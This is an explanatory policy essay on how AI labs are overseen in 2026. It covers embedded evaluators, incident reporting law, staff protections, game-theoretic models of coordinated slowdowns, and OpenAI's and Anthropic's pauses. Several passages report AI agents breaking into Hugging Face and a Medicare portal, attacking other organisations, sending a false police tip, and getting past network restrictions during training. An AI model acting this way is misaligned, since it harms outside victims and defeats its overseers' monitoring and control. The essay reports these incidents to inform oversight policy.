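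Anthropic's policy bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its risk reports, and says reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Accenture is large enough that it easily meets the second condition. Whether a joint business counts as a financial interest is debatable, and Anthropic has not said that the rule covers embedded evaluators.

Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that such work should not be funded this way. The company would prefer pooled or government money in the long run, and says it is paying now because the work is urgent.

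METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Critics such as David Sacks still question its independence because it has ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of these people know one another or have worked for the companies. A public fund that paid several competing evaluators would prevent any single company from threatening an evaluator's income, though it would not remove these ties.

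For now, the companies can largely choose their evaluators. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an agreement at the White House to undergo independent evaluations, but Tom's Guide notes this oversight is voluntary. Anthropic says nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Late news of incidents

Most outside reviews start from incidents a company has already disclosed, and disclosure can be slow. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

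A delay can mean a company was slow to notice an incident, slow to report it, or both. Anthropic took ten weeks to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI was also slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, but then disclosed it within about a day.

Reporting deadlines usually start when the company discovers the incident, so they do little about slow detection. A company with poor monitoring can benefit, because it finds fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. A good law would require monitoring as well as reporting.

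### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act all call for large developers to publish or maintain frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but the companies still write most of the contents. Anthropic (2026) counts these laws among the successes of its original policy because they turned a voluntary practice into a legal requirement.

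SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state the private reports on internal use described earlier. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the same information as these private reports and the ones expected under the EU code. If so, other companies could publish something similar without much extra work.

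As passed in 2025, SB 53 also gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if somebody is injured or killed, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so a company might reasonably conclude that the law did not require it to report such an attack.

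Companies had no general federal duty to report incidents when METR's investigation came out in August. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, said he could not tell whether the attack was unprecedented, because reporting was voluntary. He supports two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Since the false police tip, US officials have required companies to notify those affected, but the public may still not hear about an incident.

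Laws that hold a company to its own framework can also encourage it to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to meet its legal obligations. Nathan Calvin, the AI safety advocate, calls it weaker than the main policy and says it contains no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Both could be right. A company has good reason to avoid legal liability for ambitious goals it might miss, but those goals then stay voluntary. A legislature could avoid this by setting some minimum standards itself.

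### What staff may say

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, if they know about it and can speak without a heavy financial loss. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported on it.

Anthropic's current policy bars it from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public or revealing that such an agreement exists. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can report to someone other than the official who runs it. These are good rules, but Anthropic could change them, as it has changed others.

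Anthropic has already reduced how much of its risk reports most employees can see. In February it promised to share complete reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Since July it has had to share them with at least 200 people, while everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with a few redactions. Anthropic said it was growing and some information was too sensitive to share so widely. But it had also described employees as a check on its redactions, because they could object if the public version left out too much, and fewer of them can now compare that version with the complete report.

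SB 53 protects employees who work on such risks if they warn the authorities or their managers of a catastrophic danger, but it gives much less protection to those who go to a newspaper. These cases can be hard to judge without access to the facts, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI fired three monitoring researchers fairly in October. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, the researchers' colleagues may now be more careful about what they share.

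### The case for some secrecy

Companies do have to keep some things private. Anthropic's policy allows redactions to obey the law, protect trade secrets and people's privacy, and keep dangerous information from the public. A detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the attack. Details of how AI speeds up research could help rivals go faster, which is how Anthropic defended the redactions in METR's November report.

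Outside reviewers can also be a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that somebody had stolen a key to an AI company's models from a computer that a METR researcher had set up personally. METR noticed a large rise in use that did not come from its tests. It found no sign that the thief had got anything else, and it tightened its rules for staff. The damage seems to have been limited, but a similar theft from an embedded evaluator could be far worse, since the evaluator might have access to unreleased models and internal documents.

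Candour can also harm a company's reputation. Anthropic's August report led to headlines about the gap in its biological safeguards, which outsiders might never have discovered. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to. A company that publishes less may look safer because nobody knows what went wrong there. Requiring every company to publish the same information would remove much of the disadvantage of being candid.

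A trusted inspector could still see information that the public cannot. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets. One commenter on METR's Hugging Face report asked that AI investigators have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. An agency like that could keep a company's secrets while deciding for itself what to investigate, how long to spend on it and what conclusions to publish.

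## Would one company's restraint lower the risk?

Outside inspectors could check whether a company keeps its safety promises, but they could not stop its rivals from moving faster. By July 2026, America's AI leaders increasingly agreed that progress might soon have to slow down, but that no single company could risk going first, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped the industry would slow down, while the company described how AI was speeding up its research.

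### If one company stops, does another take its place?

A company that stops building stronger models will probably lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. If the rivals then build the same models a little later, the lasting effect is mainly that a company worried enough to stop has less influence over how they are built. Benton writes that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped by this argument, because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. Bengio rejects the argument because he thinks nobody is ready to build such systems safely.

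The effect of one company's restraint depends largely on whether the danger comes from every company that builds a very powerful model or only from the first. If three companies each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of such a model, the chance that at least one of them does is about 14%. If one company stops and the other two continue, that chance falls to just under 10%.

But one company's restraint could raise the risk if the first company to build such a model can use it to keep the others from doing harm. The overall risk would then depend on which company builds it first. If the leader has a 5% chance of losing control and the runner-up has a 15% chance, the leader triples the risk by stopping.

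The incidents of 2026 fit the first case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's broke into other organisations, and neither company could have protected the other's victims by staying ahead. The second case is about superintelligence, which nobody has experience with.

People who want one company to stop on its own also doubt that its rivals would carry on as before. The leaders of rival companies called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation, and a shutdown would probably alarm governments far more than the resignation did. But an alarmed government could still choose to race. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

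Rivals also copy the leader's methods and hurry their own releases to match it. If the leader stopped, they would have to develop more of the methods themselves, but the immediate delay would probably be short. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker.

Models that anyone can download are also close behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months on benchmark scores. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. This limits how much time a company can gain by holding a model back. Anthropic held its first Mythos models back for about four months. If it had held them back for two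 years, attackers could probably have downloaded something similar long before they were released.

### A game in which each company wants to stop second

If one company stopped, it might also be easier for others to follow. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh built a mathematical model to find out why.

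The model has two companies. Each improves its technology at the same steady speed until it stops, after which it cannot start again. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either company is advancing the frontier, a disaster could permanently end the profits of both. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

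The following payoffs are made up. If both companies stop, each gets 10. If both carry on, each would earn 14, but a 50% chance of disaster reduces this to 7 on average. If only one carries on, it would earn 18 and the other 4, but the same risk reduces these to averages of 9 and 2.

| | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 9 |
| **A carries on** | A gets 9, B gets 2 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

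If a company expects its rival to stop, it does better by stopping too, with a payoff of 10 rather than 9. If it expects its rival to carry on, it does better by carrying on, with a payoff of 7 rather than 2. Both companies therefore want to stop, provided each can trust the other to stop.

If the chance of disaster were 40%, a company that carried on alone would get 10.8, more than it would get by stopping. Each company would then carry on whatever the other did, and both would end up with 8.4 instead of 10, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is easier at the higher level of risk because a company would not gain by breaking an agreement.

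The effect of one company's restraint depends heavily on what each company can observe. If two companies can each see immediately when the other stops, one can stop and the other will then want to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in that case the companies will not go past the point where neither would gain by advancing further against a rival that had stopped. They say the argument also works for more than two companies.

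In practice, a company may not learn right away that its rival has stopped. During the delay, it builds a lead, while the company that stopped first is still exposed to any disaster it causes. It then stops too when it hears the news. Each company would therefore rather stop second. If the delay is short enough, both will eventually stop, and the shorter it is, the less far they go past the safe point. A long enough delay can make it rational for both to race until disaster strikes.

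Each company must also judge how likely its rival is to be willing to stop. The next table continues the made-up example, with this estimate labeled "trust". The last two columns give the minimum trust at which stopping beats the alternative.

| When news of a stop arrives | Payoff for stopping first | Payoff for stopping second | Trust needed to stop first | Trust needed to stop on an agreed date |
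|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a year | 5 | 9.3 | Never worth it | 88% |
| After a few months | 7.2 | 9.6 | 96% | 93% |
| After a few weeks | 8 | 9.8 | 83% | 96% |

If news of a stop takes a few weeks to reach the rival, a company that stops first gets a payoff of 8 if its rival is willing to stop too, and 2 if it isn't. Racing would get the company 7, so stopping first is better if it is at least 83% sure that its rival is willing.

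With an agreed date, the temptation is instead to carry on briefly and check that the other company has stopped. If news travels fast, a company that does this gives up only 0.2 if its rival is honest, and avoids being left with 2 if it is not. Faster news makes an agreed date harder to keep, even though it makes going first easier. Two companies with 90% trust in each other could stop together if news took a year, or one after the other if it took weeks, but could do neither if it took months.

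Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern and call transparency "double-edged". In their numerical example, stopping safely is worth more than eight times as much as racing, and the pattern appears when trust is only about 8%. When the stakes are this high, companies can cooperate with very little trust. In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark of Anthropic summed up the lesson as "trust, but verify" and compared it to nuclear arms control. Fudenberg and Koh's model also suggests that slow or partial verification could be worse than none.

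In a follow-up paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let companies pause and resume. The danger depends on how far the best model is ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. When the risk is low, the companies race, and when it is high, they keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide their strongest models for a while, because one could build a large lead before the other could respond. This is another reason for outsiders to know about unreleased models.

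Both papers assume that the companies agree on how dangerous the technology is. Mark Zuckerberg wants to move at full speed, and a company that sees little danger will act much like a rival that never stops. But the companies in the model care only about profits. Real executives should find restraint easier if they also care about everyone else a disaster would hurt.

### What happened when OpenAI paused

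OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026. First, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work in which they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restored this work piece by piece. It also found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

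OpenAI's rivals did not join its pause. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the pause with Meta's acceleration. On August 28, OpenAI itself began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

The second pause was shorter but covered more of OpenAI's work. OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it got past its network restrictions on September 20. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had fixed the gap and retested the system. OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use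 Of Top AI Models*. The pause ended on October 1.

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra during this time, and Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate. He thought Anthropic was far enough ahead to hold back new top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. But by late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models, and Google had released four versions of Gemini 4.

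No rival visibly matched either of OpenAI's pauses, but this is only weak evidence that restraint would never spread. The pauses were short, and OpenAI presented them as repairs to its own systems, not as an invitation for others to pause. It also described the two-week pause in the past tense, so competitors had no chance to respond while it was happening. The pauses set OpenAI back, but it was soon releasing frontier models again, so a few weeks evidently did not stop it from competing.

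Anthropic announced a delay of its own on November 30. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no incident had caused the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress. He called six weeks "very substantial". Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China.

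Commitments that require less sacrifice have spread faster. In September, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei also asks recruits who came because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done this.

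### Two proposals for slowing down together

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. More than 1,200 had signed within days. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it, Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

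The signers wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time" and did not yet have the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not ask for an immediate pause. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The wording probably helped the letter gain signatures, because people can agree that the tools are needed without agreeing on when to use them, but it also means that no company has to do anything.

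Amodei's position became more specific over the year. In January he still thought governments should start with transparency laws, which Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* considered much too slow for someone who expected powerful AI within a year or two. In September he proposed starting with evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and eventually working with other countries, including China. In November he set out five elements for US legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists:

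- Companies would assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

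Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would give people time to study each model before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic already waits 14 days before using it in research on future models, except for safety work.

The wait limits how often the cycle can repeat, but not how much more capable each model can be than the last. If every model needs its predecessor's help from the start, a 90-day wait allows at most about four new generations a year, while a 14-day wait allows 26.

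The letter and the plan complement each other, because the signers asked for the means to slow the whole world's progress, while Amodei described what US law should require. He calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants stricter limits than Amodei's and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, thinks Amodei's plan goes too far. He argues that it has no way to keep the regulators in check and that its rules would protect the companies that can afford lawyers.

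In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that the law could stop a company from gaming its risk assessments. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes slowing releases but not development, as governments do with new medicines. This would burden the companies less than slowing development, but it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because that happened during an internal test.

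### Antitrust, China and verification

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they make or when they sell it. A joint slowdown could look like such an agreement, even if the companies' motives were good. In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI laws urged the companies to coordinate on pacing. But a letter from state lawmakers doesn't protect a company from a federal antitrust case.

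The law discourages companies from agreeing on a date to stop, but a company can usually still stop first by itself. Legislation like Amodei's would avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of a deal with its rivals. In the meantime, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint safety standards body by early 2027. OpenAI says it will work on voluntary standards with or without government support. Common safety standards are probably easier to defend in court than an agreement on speed.

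The usual objection to a long American pause is that China could catch up. Anthropic has argued that democracies must stay ahead in AI, and Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports, partly to preserve the lead that would give American companies time to slow down. China suspects that American calls for a slowdown are meant to stop it from catching up, and dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Chip controls therefore give American companies more time but make it harder to agree on a joint slowdown later. With a lead of six to twelve months, American companies could delay for a few weeks, and probably for two or three months, without China joining them and still stay ahead, but they would lose their lead if they paused for several years.

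An agreement would also need a way to catch cheating. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that a slowdown could be useful but would be harder to verify than traditional arms control, according to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026). Inspectors can count missiles, but it is hard to tell computers training a new model from computers running an old one for customers.

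The think tank IFP wants governments to speed up work on verification technology now. It also wants companies to publish more about how computing power, data and design affect what their models can do. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* sets out IFP's argument that most frontier companies in the US and China already know these general relationships, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two countries.

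American companies could verify one another's restraint sooner than the United States and China could. METR has people working inside Anthropic and will have access inside OpenAI, so it could in principle confirm within weeks that both companies had stopped a certain kind of training. An agreement with China would need inspectors that both governments trusted.

### What to drop alone and what needs agreement

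A company should stop a practice on its own if stopping protects people whatever its rivals do, and if the company can bear the losses. It needs an agreement or a law when rivals could cancel most of the benefit by continuing the practice.

| Disputed practice | Worth dropping alone | Needs agreement or law |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding how reasoning looks | Letting graders see the chain of thought | Designs that let models reason without writing |
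| Running unreleased models with weak safeguards | Tests without monitoring or a sealed network | Research computers that keep some outside connections |
| Letting models build their successors | Putting a new model to work before checking it | Automating research without long waits |
| Releasing models with known flaws | Releasing flaws that other companies have largely fixed | Releasing flaws that nobody yet knows how to fix |
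| Writing and reporting on their own rules | Vetoes over outside reviewers and slow incident reports | Rules that let a company proceed because its rivals do |

Companies could stop most of the practices in the middle column at little expense. Monitoring every test costs more than withholding a model's reasoning from graders, but OpenAI already pays for it and remains competitive. A company that seals off its tests also prevents its own agents from attacking outsiders during testing, even if its competitors are careless.

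The practices in the last column give a company a lasting advantage over rivals that avoid them. If a design that reasons internally is much more capable, a company that refuses to use it will fall behind, and its rivals' models will still be just as hard to monitor. A flaw that nobody can fix may delay a release indefinitely, while customers can buy a rival's model with the same flaw.

A wait that a company could almost manage alone today may soon be practical only if every company has to observe it. If a model takes a year to build, a 90-day wait adds about a quarter to the time per model, which a leading company might accept. If AI cuts the building time to 60 days, a company that waits needs 150 days per model, and a rival that never waits can build five models in the time the first company builds two. The companies would find it easier to agree on a wait now than after their research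 has sped up.
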